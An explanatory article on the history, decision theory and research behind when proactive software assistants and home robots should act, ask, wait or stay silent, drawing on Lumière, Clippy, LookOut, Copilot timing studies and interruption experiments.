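# When helpful AI assistants and home robots should hold back, wait or keep their distance

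## What does it mean for a helpful agent to hold back?

A proactive agent is a software assistant or robot that offers help or acts without being asked at that moment. It holds back when it could help now but instead does nothing, waits, or helps in a way that takes less of the person's attention. Researchers have studied when software should hold back since at least 1993. They began with office programs and now study home robots and assistants built on language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT).

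Suppose a cook is browning onions in one pan and has a sauce in another that will burn if nobody stirs it. The assistant on the cook's phone has just received a message that the guests will be half an hour late. A robot with an arm is nearby and could clear the counter of peelings, a dirty knife and a bowl of cloudy water that the cook saved to thin the sauce.

The assistant and the robot have five choices between them:

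- Do nothing. The robot leaves the counter alone, because this cook likes to have everything within reach.
- Wait for a better moment. The assistant keeps the message until the onions are off the heat.
- Ask first. The robot asks whether it may take the bowl.
- Help without drawing attention. The assistant puts the message on the phone's screen without a sound, or the robot empties the dishwasher on the far side of the room.
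- Keep a physical distance. The robot stays out of the space between stove and sink, whatever else it is doing.

An agent can combine these (a robot can ask its question from the doorway). Doing nothing and waiting look the same while they last, and *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats them as one. Its agent chooses between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, and the value of silence includes the chance to watch longer and step in later. This works mathematically, but a builder still has to decide what happens to the postponed offer. The agent in *FLUID* (2026), which guides people through practical tasks, prepares a remark and may then speak it, hold it or discard it as the evidence changes. When it defers to the user, it stops mid-sentence, holds its queued remarks until the user has finished, and drops any about a step the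 user has already left. An agent would likewise have to hold the message about the guests and drop it once dinner is on the table, when it is no longer useful.

The survey's four modes don't include keeping distance. Distance should be a separate mode for agents with bodies, because a robot can block the way to the sink even when it is silent and idle.

### The basic terms

Under Tang and colleagues' definition, a system is proactive only if it supplies something its instructions left open, such as the timing or the goal, and was free to stay silent. Speaking first is not enough. A kitchen timer does not qualify, because the cook set its trigger in advance. The assistant does qualify if it works out for itself that the late guests affect the cooking and chooses when to mention them.

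Mixed initiative means that either the person or the system may start the next step. For example, a cook might ask the assistant to convert cups to grams, and the assistant might later mention, unprompted, that the oven is still cold.

An interruption is anything an agent does that draws a person's attention from what they are doing. Asking a question is often polite and usually safer than acting, but it still interrupts. "May I take this bowl?" draws the cook's attention from cooking even when the answer is yes.

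A false alarm is help that the agent offers or gives when the person does not want it, as when the robot pours away the cooking water. A miss is help that the agent withholds when the person does want it, as when nobody mentions the delay and the food is ready half an hour before the guests are. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) build their agent around the difference in harm between these two errors. They write that false alarms wear down trust and add mental load, while misses deprive the person of timely help. Either error can be the worse one. A needless remark about the oven takes a second or two of the cook's time, but the water cannot be recovered.

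Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the cook wants to hear a message at 70%. If it is well calibrated, the cook will want the message about seven times in ten over many such moments. Calibration matters because the agent uses these probabilities to compare the expected value of speaking with that of staying silent. If it overestimates the chance that the cook wants a message, it will speak too often even when it applies its rule correctly.

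### Silence has a price, and skill can annoy

Doing nothing has consequences. The cook plans without knowing what the assistant left unsaid, and serves dinner with no one at the table. Mistaken silence is also hard to detect. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent can see when a poor suggestion is rejected, but if it stays quiet, it cannot observe whether the person needed help. A designer who counts only complaints will therefore hear about nearly every false alarm and almost no misses, and will keep making the agent intervene less.

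The opposite error is to assume that a good enough helper is always welcome. Even human experts can mislead the people they are trying to help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a study that preceded the building of a help system for the Excel spreadsheet program. Experts in a separate room watched a user's screen and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, though typically with much uncertainty and sometimes only after a period of confusion. When they guessed wrong, users still took the advice seriously and started trying the features it described. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right, and sent more of the same. With practice they became more conservative, broke their advice into small steps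 and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

That finding is old but still relevant, because it does not depend on the technology. The helpers were people who knew the program well, and their advice still slowed users down. Tang and colleagues argue more generally that even a high-quality answer can do net harm if it comes at the wrong time.

Language models can also fail in a simpler way, by offering help too often. Fu and colleagues tested several on 233 recorded stretches of coding, writing and daily life, with a panel of AI models as judges. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, caught 98% of the moments that called for help, but about 52% of its offers were false alarms. The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught every such moment, with about 65% false alarms. Catch rates this high are not evidence of good judgement, because an agent that offers help at nearly every opportunity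 will miss almost nothing.

### Agents against direct manipulation

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether software should take the initiative at all. Shneiderman and Maes debated the question at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) contains excerpts from their debates.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents, by which she meant programs that know their user's habits and interests, adapt as these change, keep running while the user does other things, and take the initiative. She thought people needed agents because they were overloaded. Computers now connected them to a vast, changing network, new users had little training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. People in that position, she argued, delegate. She would not want to repair a car even if it had a perfect interface for repairing the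 engine, and she did not mind giving up control over the details as long as the job got done.

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. In a direct manipulation interface, the user points at visible objects, every action is quick and reversible, and the result shows immediately. Shneiderman wanted users to be able to predict what the system would do, because they could not otherwise take responsibility for the outcome. He also doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice. As an example, he described a chart of 4,700 young offenders that contained odd lines of dots. His team first took the lines for a bug, but they turned out to be arrests from drug raids.

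Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague had been taking pictures of the debate with it, and almost all of them were useless because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was the poster behind the speakers.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than their titles suggest. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces and said that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive machinery "below the table", like the engine controls that a driver never sees, as long as the visible part stayed predictable. They still disagreed largely because they had different kinds of tasks in mind. Maes said she had chosen problems where errors do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page. Shneiderman's examples included cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators switch off automatic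 systems they cannot predict. A home robot does not fit Maes's condition, since some of its errors, such as mishandling a hot pan, can burn someone.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

During that debate, Microsoft was testing the question on its customers. Its research division had started the Lumière project in 1993. The system watched for signs that a user might need help, such as searching through several menus, pausing suddenly or undoing an action. It then estimated what kind of help the user needed and, separately, how likely the user was to welcome it at that moment. It offered help only when that likelihood passed a threshold the user had set.

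In Horvitz's *Lumiere Project*, the prototype gave advice in a small window that did not take over the keyboard. Each piece of advice came with a slider marked "bother me less" and "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it showed "Sorry for the Bother" and vanished, and the system did not repeat the offer until its best guesses had changed.

In January 1997 Microsoft shipped a descendant of this work, the Office Assistant, whose default character was an animated paperclip that became known as Clippy. Horvitz and colleagues list what changed on the way:

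| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| Knowledge of the user | A lasting profile of skills | None |
| Evidence | Patterns of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| What brought up unrequested help | An estimated probability above the user's threshold | Simple rules |

The last row matters most. The Office team kept the part of Lumière that worked out what help to give, but ran it only when the user asked. They left out the part that judged whether to offer help unprompted, and instead used a set of rules to make the character appear with tips. Horvitz writes that when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried it would distract people.

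Clippy's best-known rule was triggered when a user typed "Dear", a name and the return key. The paperclip then displayed a message saying that the user seemed to be writing a letter and offering help. Steven Sinofsky, a former Office executive, calls this "really the mistake" in the Clippy chapter of his memoir, *Hardcore Software*. Users who accepted the offer faced a complicated series of dialog boxes, so the help was poor as well as unwanted. Sinofsky writes that the Assistant was as much the researchers' work as the Office team's, and he rejects the claim that product managers spoiled good science. In his account, the Bayesian method (which updates probabilities as evidence comes in) was inadequate at the time because Office had too many commands to guess among.

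Both accounts can be partly right. A threshold set by the user would probably have stopped the letter tip from appearing for people who hated it. But it would not have improved the guesses, and a method that worked for 40 problems in one program might well have worked poorly for thousands. Clippy's failure is good evidence against crude triggers, but it doesn't show much about careful ones, because Office customers never got the version with the threshold.

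In April 2001, Microsoft announced that the Assistant would be off by default in the next version, Office XP (Microsoft, 2001). Fortune (2016) later called the character "almost universally reviled". According to Tom's Hardware, users could no longer summon it at all from Office 2007 on.

### From calendars to kitchens

Two years after Office 97, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described a less intrusive program called LookOut. It read the email its user had open and estimated whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked, or drafted the appointment without asking. It could delay an offer until the user had had time to read the message, and in manual mode it could show only a red check mark on a small icon. If it asked a question and got no answer, it withdrew. Horvitz modeled LookOut on a "courteous butler". This calendar tool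 already had every choice in the kitchen example except physical distance.

LookOut timed its help mainly based on the message on the screen. Other Microsoft research used broader signs of how busy a person was. Microsoft's *Jogger* page describes BusyBody, which uses a person's desktop activity, conversation and location to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be, and Coordinate, which predicts when a person will be present and when they will next check their email.

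LookOut could help with one thing and the Lumière prototype with about forty, so most of the time they had nothing to offer and stayed silent. An assistant built on a language model can find something to say at almost any moment of a person's day, so it has to judge when to hold back. Agents now face this choice in more settings. The agent in *ProACT* (2026) sits in a group chat and chooses at every turn between silence and a message to the whole group, with instructions to keep quiet when the members are already sorting out a difficulty themselves. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), which considers a voice agent alongside sighted people who give assistance remotely, calls the question of if, how and when an agent should start something unprompted an "enduring problem". The personal assistants that companies launched in 2026 raise the question again for ordinary customers, and home robots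 must also decide where to stand.

### Refusal, inability and permission

A robot holds back when it chooses not to give help that is harmless in itself and that nobody has requested at that moment. A robot may also be idle for other reasons. If the cook asks for help with something dangerous and the robot declines, that is a refusal, because the cook wants the help and the objection is to the act itself. If the robot cannot grip a wet bowl, or has not noticed the counter, it lacks an ability.

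Tang and colleagues treat permission separately from the weighing of benefits and drawbacks. An agent without authority to act may ask for it, but may not go ahead without it, however large the expected benefit. A robot that the household has barred from touching knives is obeying a rule, rather than weighing benefits, when it leaves a knife on the counter. An agent can also have a duty to speak. A smoke detector, for example, must sound the alarm when it detects smoke, so the question of tact doesn't arise.

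These distinctions matter in testing, because a robot that notices nothing will never raise a false alarm. A tester should ask the kitchen robot to clear the counter before crediting it with restraint. If it does the job well, it may have chosen not to act earlier.

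## When is it better to do nothing, ask or wait?

An agent that is able and allowed to help still has to decide whether its help is worth the disturbance. Horvitz set out a rule for this decision in the 1999 paper on LookOut, the email scheduling assistant. The agent estimates how likely the person is to want help, works out the expected value of each possible action, and picks the action with the highest value. Designers were still building on this rule in 2025.

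### A threshold for acting

Suppose the kitchen robot is considering whether to clear away the cook's peelings. The cook either wants this or doesn't, and the robot either does it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good the outcome is for the person. These values are only an illustration:

| | Cook wants the counter cleared | Cook does not want it cleared |
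|---|---|---|
| Robot acts | 1 | 0.6 |
| Robot does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Clearing the counter when the cook doesn't want help scores 0.6 because the robot briefly gets in the way. Doing nothing when the cook wants help scores 0.4 because the cook has to clear the counter alone.

Let p be the probability that the cook wants the help, given everything the robot has observed. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

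- Act: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- Do nothing: p × u(not act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(not act, unwanted)

With the values in the table, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4p and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6p. As p rises, acting gets better and doing nothing gets worse, so the two lines cross once. The crossing point is the threshold probability, p*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

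p* = [u(not act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] / ([u(not act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted)] + [u(act, wanted) − u(not act, wanted)])

The difference in the numerator is how much worse it is to give unwanted help than to leave the person alone. The last difference is how much better it is to give wanted help than to withhold it. The threshold is the first difference divided by the sum of the two. Here it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4, so the robot should clear the counter if it estimates more than a 40% chance that the cook wants this.

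Now suppose the cook is pouring hot caramel and concentrating hard. An unwanted approach is much worse, so its value falls from 0.6 to, say, 0.1, and the threshold rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A robot that sees a 50% chance that the cook wants help should act in the ordinary case but hold back during the pouring. Horvitz points out that a cook's hurry has the opposite effect, because it makes missing help worse. If the value of missing help fell from the original table's 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold would drop to about 0.31. So it can be right to act when help is probably unwanted, or to hold back when it is probably wanted.

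### When a question is worth asking

Horvitz adds asking as a third option, with separate utilities for when the person wants the help and when they don't. Asking is typically better than taking an unwanted action but worse than doing what the person wanted without asking.

Say that asking is worth 0.85 either way. One can get this figure by assuming that the cook answers truthfully and the robot then does the right thing, which is worth 1, less 0.15 for the bother of answering. Doing nothing, at 1 − 0.6p, beats 0.85 only while p is below 0.25. Acting, at 0.6 + 0.4p, beats it only once p is above 0.625. The single threshold has become two:

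- below 0.25, do nothing
- from 0.25 to 0.625, ask
- above 0.625, act

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question. At the old threshold of 0.4, acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.76, and on either side of it one of them is worth more. If a question were worth less than 0.76, the robot should therefore never ask, however unsure it was. For the cook pouring caramel, the figure is 0.64. A question might well be worth less than that because it also breaks the cook's concentration, and then the robot should just choose between acting and leaving the cook alone.

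A fixed 0.85 is crude, because some questions are more useful than others. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead calculates the value of each question. The agent considers the answers it might get, estimates how well it could act after each one, averages the results by how likely the answers are, and subtracts a penalty for asking. Tang and colleagues point out that, in this kind of calculation, a question has no value as information if no answer would change what the agent does next, though it might still be worth asking out of politeness. The value of a single question also doesn't show how many questions a person will put up with during a task.

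### How LookOut applied the rule

Horvitz trained a text classifier to estimate p, here the chance that the user wanted scheduling help. He used about 1,000 email messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When the user opened a message, the classifier calculated p from the text.

LookOut did nothing if this probability was below a lower threshold, asked the user if it was between the lower and upper thresholds, and drafted the appointment if it was above the upper one. When LookOut did nothing, the user could still start it by clicking its icon. In one mode, it asked through an animated character that listened for a spoken answer. The user could correct a draft before saving it. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

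To time the offers, Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The delay lasted seconds and increased with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used such a curve to decide how long to wait before making its offer, and could fit a new curve to an individual user.

If the user didn't answer, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and withdrew. It waited longer before withdrawing when the probability that the user wanted help was higher, or when it heard the user say something like "hmmm". If the user said "not now" or "go away", it withdrew at once.

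The paper lists twelve design principles, and the ones that bear on restraint mostly work by changing the utilities:

- **Make the service easy to call and to stop.** If the cook can summon the robot with a word, silence costs less when help is wanted. Raising that value from 0.4 to 0.8 in the first example lifts the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.67.
- **Make wrong guesses cheap.** An offer that times out, or that a shake of the head dismisses, does less harm. Raising the value of unwanted action from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the threshold to about 0.14.
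- **Do less, but do it correctly.** When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most likely week instead of guessing at an appointment.
- **Consider putting the action off** until it will distract less.

The first two conflict. Making an assistant easy to summon and easy to dismiss makes it less serious when the assistant speaks up too rarely or too often, but the designer still has to decide how often it should speak up.

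Horvitz's paper describes the system and the timing data, but it reports no trial comparing people who used LookOut with people who had only the ordinary calendar. It shows that someone could build software around the rule, but not whether users were better off with it.

### The value of waiting

The threshold compares acting now with not acting. Often the better choice is to act later.

Suppose the message about the late guests is worth 10 points to the cook now, on a new scale, and loses 0.5 points for every minute the assistant holds it. Interrupting subtracts 6 points while the onions need watching, but only 1 at the next breakpoint, the boundary between two steps of the cooking. Speaking now is worth 10 − 6 = 4 points. If the breakpoint is four minutes away, waiting for it is worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. In general, waiting t minutes for the breakpoint is worth 9 − 0.5t, so waiting is better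 if the breakpoint is less than ten minutes away.

The assistant will rarely know when the next breakpoint is coming. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat the moment when a busy person becomes free as random. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the value lost per minute is smaller than the rate at which the person is likely to become free, multiplied by the disruption that waiting until then would avoid. For the cook, waiting for a breakpoint reduces disruption by 5, and each minute of delay loses 0.5 in value. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the rate is above 0.1 per minute, which means an average wait of under ten minutes. This matches the earlier result, except that the wait is now an average rather than a known time.

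If the loss and the chance of a breakpoint both stay constant, this comparison has the same result at every moment, so the assistant should either speak at once or wait for a breakpoint, however long that takes. A deadline makes sense when the loss speeds up. If the cook plans to put the fish in the oven at twenty past seven, the message loses little of its value before then and most of it at that point. The assistant should wait for a breakpoint but speak shortly before twenty past, even if the cook is busy. Achloptas and Horvitz call this bounded deferral. The system holds an alert until the person is free or a maximum time has passed.

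An alert is also worth less if the person would soon have found out anyway. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, measure the value of an email alert by the delay it removes. If the cook is going to look at the phone in four minutes, an alert now saves four minutes at 0.5 each, or 2, which is less than the 6 lost by interrupting. They also consider delivering messages together. If getting each of two messages early is worth 4, neither justifies an interruption that loses 6, but together they are worth 8 and may justify one. They warn that adding the values can overstate the total when the messages contain some of the same information.

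If an assistant waits until a person is free, the delay is likely to be short. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani collected 4,803 busy spells from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes. Using a week of email for two of these people, they also calculated that holding each alert for up to four minutes would have cut the number arriving at busy times from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other.

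These are large reductions for a short delay, but the employees set their own rules for what counted as "busy", based on which program they were using and whether a microphone picked up conversation. Some of the 43-second spells may have ended when someone switched windows while still working on the same problem. The email result was calculated from logs, so nobody actually experienced the quieter week.

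An agent that waits may also learn something. In the peelings example, if a minute of watching would show for certain whether the cook wanted the counter cleared, the robot could then do the right thing in either case, for a value of 1 minus the loss from the delay. Watching would be better than asking whenever that loss was less than 0.15. In practice, watching seldom settles a question so completely, but it doesn't interrupt anyone.

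### Where the utilities come from

Everything so far has used invented numbers. A working system needs real ones, and there are several ways of getting them.

Decision theorists have a standard method for measuring utility with gambles. The best possible outcome is given a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For an outcome in between, a person chooses between having it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of q at which the person has no preference. For example, if a cook is indifferent between clearing the counter alone and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, then clearing it alone has a utility of 0.4.

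Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, compared two ways of measuring how much people value help from a toolbar that suggested text styles in PowerPoint. Thirteen people imagined using the toolbar while they answered. Another eight did ten small tasks with each option before choosing between them. The two groups' average utilities differed, with people who had used the toolbar tending to value help more, including partly correct and even some wrong suggestions. The groups were small, and only one of the 18 outcomes differed significantly when tested alone, so the direction of the difference is uncertain. The more useful finding is that utilities varied widely from person to person, even for such minor help, so one set of default utilities will be wrong for many users. The hands-on method took about two hours per person, which few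 customers would tolerate.

In some jobs, utility can be measured in time. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2023) applies the threshold to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. Each suggestion takes time to check, plus any time spent waiting for it to appear. Accepting it saves the difference between the time needed to write the code and the time needed to edit the suggestion. If checking takes 5 seconds, writing takes 40 and editing takes 20, Copilot should show the suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 5 / (40 − 20), or 25%.

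They couldn't estimate the terms in this definition. Their best model of checking time explained 13% of the variation, hardly better than guessing the median each time, and editing and writing times looked even harder to predict. Their fallback was to predict only whether programmers would accept a suggestion, and to hide the suggestions least likely to be accepted. On records from 535 programmers, this would have hidden about a quarter of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected about 95% of those.

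Acceptance can be a poor measure of a suggestion's value, because people readily accept fragments that are too short to be wrong but save them almost no effort. When Mozannar and colleagues used predicted acceptance to choose among suggestions, it often favoured very short ones. Given a task description and the first line of a correct solution, their model frequently gave its top score to a fragment from the first fifth of the answer. An assistant that learns only from acceptance could drift towards safe, trivial suggestions.

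A third approach is to have a language model supply the numbers. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes Gumbo, an assistant that watches a person's screen and generates suggestions. For each one, a language model estimates the probability that the person would find it valuable, the benefit if so, and the costs of a false alarm and of a miss. Gumbo then makes Horvitz's comparison. This spares the user the two hours of gambles, but the utilities are a machine's guesses. If the model also counts the same benefit twice, as the benefit of helping and as the cost of a miss, the threshold comes out too low. With a benefit of 6 and a false-alarm cost of 4, the threshold is 0.4. Adding a miss cost of 6 for the same help lowers it to 0.25.

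Experiments that measure how much time people lose to interruptions, and how many errors interruptions cause, can help estimate the harm of a false alarm, but they don't show how much a particular cook minds being interrupted.

### When the probability is wrong

An error in p is harmless unless it puts p on the wrong side of a threshold. If the true chance that the cook wants the counter cleared is 60% and the robot thinks it is 90%, the robot is still right to act. If the true chance is 30% and the robot thinks it is 50%, it acts when it should have done nothing, and the cook gets 0.72 on average instead of 0.82. The loss is small because 30% is not far from the threshold, and it would be much larger if the robot were confident and badly wrong.

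The option to ask makes the rule less sensitive to errors. With a question available at 0.85, the robot should ask at both 30% and 50%, so the same mistake doesn't change what it should do.

An assistant can misjudge when to interrupt because of how its training data was collected. LookOut's classifier was initially trained on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages. If only a tenth of the messages in a real inbox concern the calendar, a message that the classifier scores at 50% has only about a 10% chance of being relevant. An assistant that uses the score without correcting it will interrupt far too often.

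In a later system, Mozannar and colleagues found that predicted and actual acceptance of code suggestions differed by about ten percentage points on average. An error of that size would matter little for most decisions but a good deal for those near the threshold. The researchers also found that the code alone leaves out useful information. In a separate set of about 1,100 suggestions, 21 programmers labelled afterwards what they had been doing at each point, such as thinking or checking documentation. Adding these labels raised prediction accuracy from 62% to 84%.

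Gumbo's developers call its confidence scores well calibrated, but they tested them on statements about the user, such as where they work, and not on whether the user would welcome a suggestion, which is the probability the threshold needs. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true (lower is better). Gumbo scored 0.17 on facts inferred from 18 people's email. On facts inferred from five people's screens it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a program would get by answering "50%" every time. The developers attribute the error to underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence.

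A single probability can also hide the difference between kinds of uncertainty. Imagine two robots that both see a 50% chance that a cook wants the counter cleared. One has watched the cook for a year and knows that he or she likes a clear counter about half the time, for no reason the robot can detect. The other arrived this morning. It has more to gain from asking about the cook's general habits, because the answer will also help it tomorrow. *Vision* (2026) argues that proactive assistants should respond to the source of their uncertainty as well as its size, and should consider whether more interaction is likely to resolve it. This proposal for future systems has not been tested. Fu and colleagues also treat the probability that a person needs help as separate from the probability that they will accept it.

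### What a one-shot rule leaves out

Horvitz's threshold is applied to each decision separately. Gumbo's developers found that, even with this rule in place, suggestions would sometimes "pour through". Each was worth showing by itself, but the rule didn't factor in how many others the person was already looking at. The developers added a limit of one suggestion per minute, which prevents sudden bursts but still allows sixty an hour and isn't derived from the utilities. In the five-person trial, poorer suggestions often came from over-eagerness, such as offering to do something the person was already finishing.

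People can also stop paying attention when alerts are frequent. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study by Slight and colleagues of nurses in UK hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 computer alerts in a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports, so it can't show that the alerts were the cause. Harder shifts might lead to both more alerts and less vigilance.

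If alerts are the cause, they could work in at least two ways. One is overload, where people have too much to do and too many uninformative alerts to sort through. The other is desensitization, or habituation, where people stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. A cap on the number of alerts should ease overload, but it would do less about desensitization to an assistant that gives the same reminder every evening.

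Silencing notifications also changes how people behave. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had office workers turn off their email notifications for a week. Some then opened their email less often, but others opened it more, so the second group benefited less than you would expect from the number of alerts removed.

In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz answers part of this. He describes systems that "continue to weigh the expected costs and benefits" of acting and not acting, and consider when to pause and learn more through dialogue or further sensing. Such an agent could revise the decision it made when a message arrived. If the cook had been busy for much longer than usual, it could update its guess about when the next breakpoint would come. Achloptas and Horvitz had acknowledged that their analysis ignored this possibility because it was made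 only once, on arrival. But reweighing the costs doesn't help if they leave out how today's interruption affects the person's response next week. The 2007 essay does not discuss habituation or lost trust.

Tang and colleagues give a fuller answer in theory, with an agent that compares the best available action with silence over the whole future. The agent tracks the long-term outcomes the user cares about and the quality of the relationship, so a false alarm that makes the cook less willing to listen tomorrow counts against speaking today. They show that helping whenever the probability of need passes a fixed threshold is not optimal in general, because the quality and risk of the particular help also matter. The agent also rules out any action with more than a set chance of severe harm before it makes the comparison. Without that limit, many small conveniences could outweigh a small risk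 of spilling hot oil. They present this as a way of analysing the problem and don't assume that existing systems solve it. Solving it would require a model of how each interruption changes a person's future behaviour.

A simpler repair stays within the 1999 rule, since Horvitz allowed the utilities to change with circumstances. In the first example, an unwanted action is worth 0.6. The robot could subtract 0.1 from that value for each offer the cook has refused in the past hour. The threshold would rise from 0.4 to about 0.45 after one refusal, 0.5 after two and about 0.54 after three. The robot would therefore hold back more with a cook who keeps refusing, and return to normal after an hour without refusals. The 0.1 is also an invented number, and to find the right one a designer would have to follow the same people over time, which the comparison of nurses did not do.

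## What does an interruption cost the person interrupted?

Researchers have measured how interruptions affect people's speed, accuracy and mood. The results support the idea that timing matters, but they conflict on whether interruptions slow people down.

### The same side task, during or between main tasks

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, varied only the timing of interruptions. Fifty people each did 18 computer tasks designed to take about 30 seconds apiece. They added four-digit numbers in their heads, counted how often a word appeared in a table, answered questions about a passage or a tournament chart, ticked matching words, and filled in registration forms. Twelve times, a window opened over their work with a side task of about 20 seconds, in which they picked a headline for a news summary or decided whether to trade some shares.

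The window opened about halfway through a main task for half the people and between tasks for the other half, so both groups did the same amount of work.

People in the mid-task group took longer on a task when it was interrupted, even without counting the time spent on the side task. The adding task took them 39.1 seconds with an interruption and 31.5 without. The slowdown ranged from 3% for the registration form to 27% for counting. Bailey and Konstan's abstract presents these percentages as a comparison with side tasks shown at boundaries, but they compare interrupted and uninterrupted tasks within the mid-task group. The two groups did not differ in overall speed, perhaps because differences between individuals hid the effect.

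The mid-task group did make more errors, about two in every ten tasks compared with about one for the other group. Surprisingly, it made as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption reserve some attention for it. They did not test this directly, but if they are right, an assistant that often interrupts harms people's work even while it is silent.

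Mid-task interruptions were also more unpleasant. On a scale from 1 to 25, where 7 means "somewhat annoying" and 13 means "annoying", people rated them 11.4 on average, compared with 7.3 for side tasks between main tasks. The paper reports this as a 64% increase, though its averages give 56%. The increase ranged from 31% for reading to 106% for counting. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 20 to 80, rose over the session by 11.7 points in the mid-task group and 6.3 in the other group.

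A short wait would have avoided this. The main tasks lasted about 30 seconds and the window opened halfway through, so holding it until the task ended would have delayed it by about 15 seconds.

### Faster work, at a price

Two years later, Mark, Gudith and Klocke found in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* that interrupted people worked faster. Their 48 participants, mostly German students, played a human resources manager who had just come back from holiday to a full inbox. They answered three sets of 12 emails, with instructions to be quick, correct and polite. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" in another room phoned or messaged them every two minutes. In one set the supervisor asked about staffing, the topic of the emails, and in the other about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

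| Average | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, interruptions excluded | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

Shorter emails probably explain only part of the time saved. When the questions were on the same topic, people wrote 7% fewer words but took 11% less time. Mark and colleagues think that people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that hurrying led to more stress, frustration and effort. The errors they counted were ones such as typos and misspelled names, so the count would not show whether a hurried answer was less helpful to its recipient.

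Interruptions on the same topic as the person's work were no less stressful than those on other topics, so a remark about the onions may still bother a cook who is busy with them.

### Why the results differ on speed

A third experiment found that interruptions caused a large loss of time but little stress, nearly the reverse of the email result. In *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress*, Conard and Marsh (2010) gave 110 students a jigsaw puzzle and interrupted some of them, once or four times, with a word search. The uninterrupted students were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted four times. The difference between the two interrupted groups was not significant. Students interrupted four times reported more stress than those who weren't interrupted, but both groups reported low levels.

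Some of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Bailey and Konstan's slowdown comes from comparing tasks done by people who expected interruptions throughout, so it would not reveal whether these people hurried all the time. The email experiment compared whole sets of emails with and without interruptions, so any general hurrying shows up in the totals. When Bailey and Konstan compared whole groups, they found no difference in speed either, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to from their headline figures.

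Some of the tasks were also easier to hurry than others. A person can write a shorter email, but cannot leave pieces out of a jigsaw or digits out of a sum. Someone who loses a running total may have to start adding again, whereas a half-written email stays on the screen.

The email writers also had time to adapt, because the supervisor contacted them at regular intervals for about 20 minutes. *More is Less*, another experiment, found that people got back to a task faster when interruptions came in a series than after a single one. This would also help explain why four interruptions slowed the puzzle solvers little more than one did. But no experiment here varied all these factors separately, so this explanation is likely but not proven.

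Mark and colleagues raise another possibility, that each interruption causes a delay immediately afterwards, which people then make up by working faster until the next one. They did not measure working speed just after each interruption, which would be needed to test this.

### Why breakpoints help

In 1986, Miyata and Norman suggested that people commit mental resources, such as attention and memory, to a task and release them when they finish it. Mental load then drops briefly until the next task begins, so an interruption at that point disrupts less. This was speculation at the time, and Bailey and Konstan based their experiment on it.

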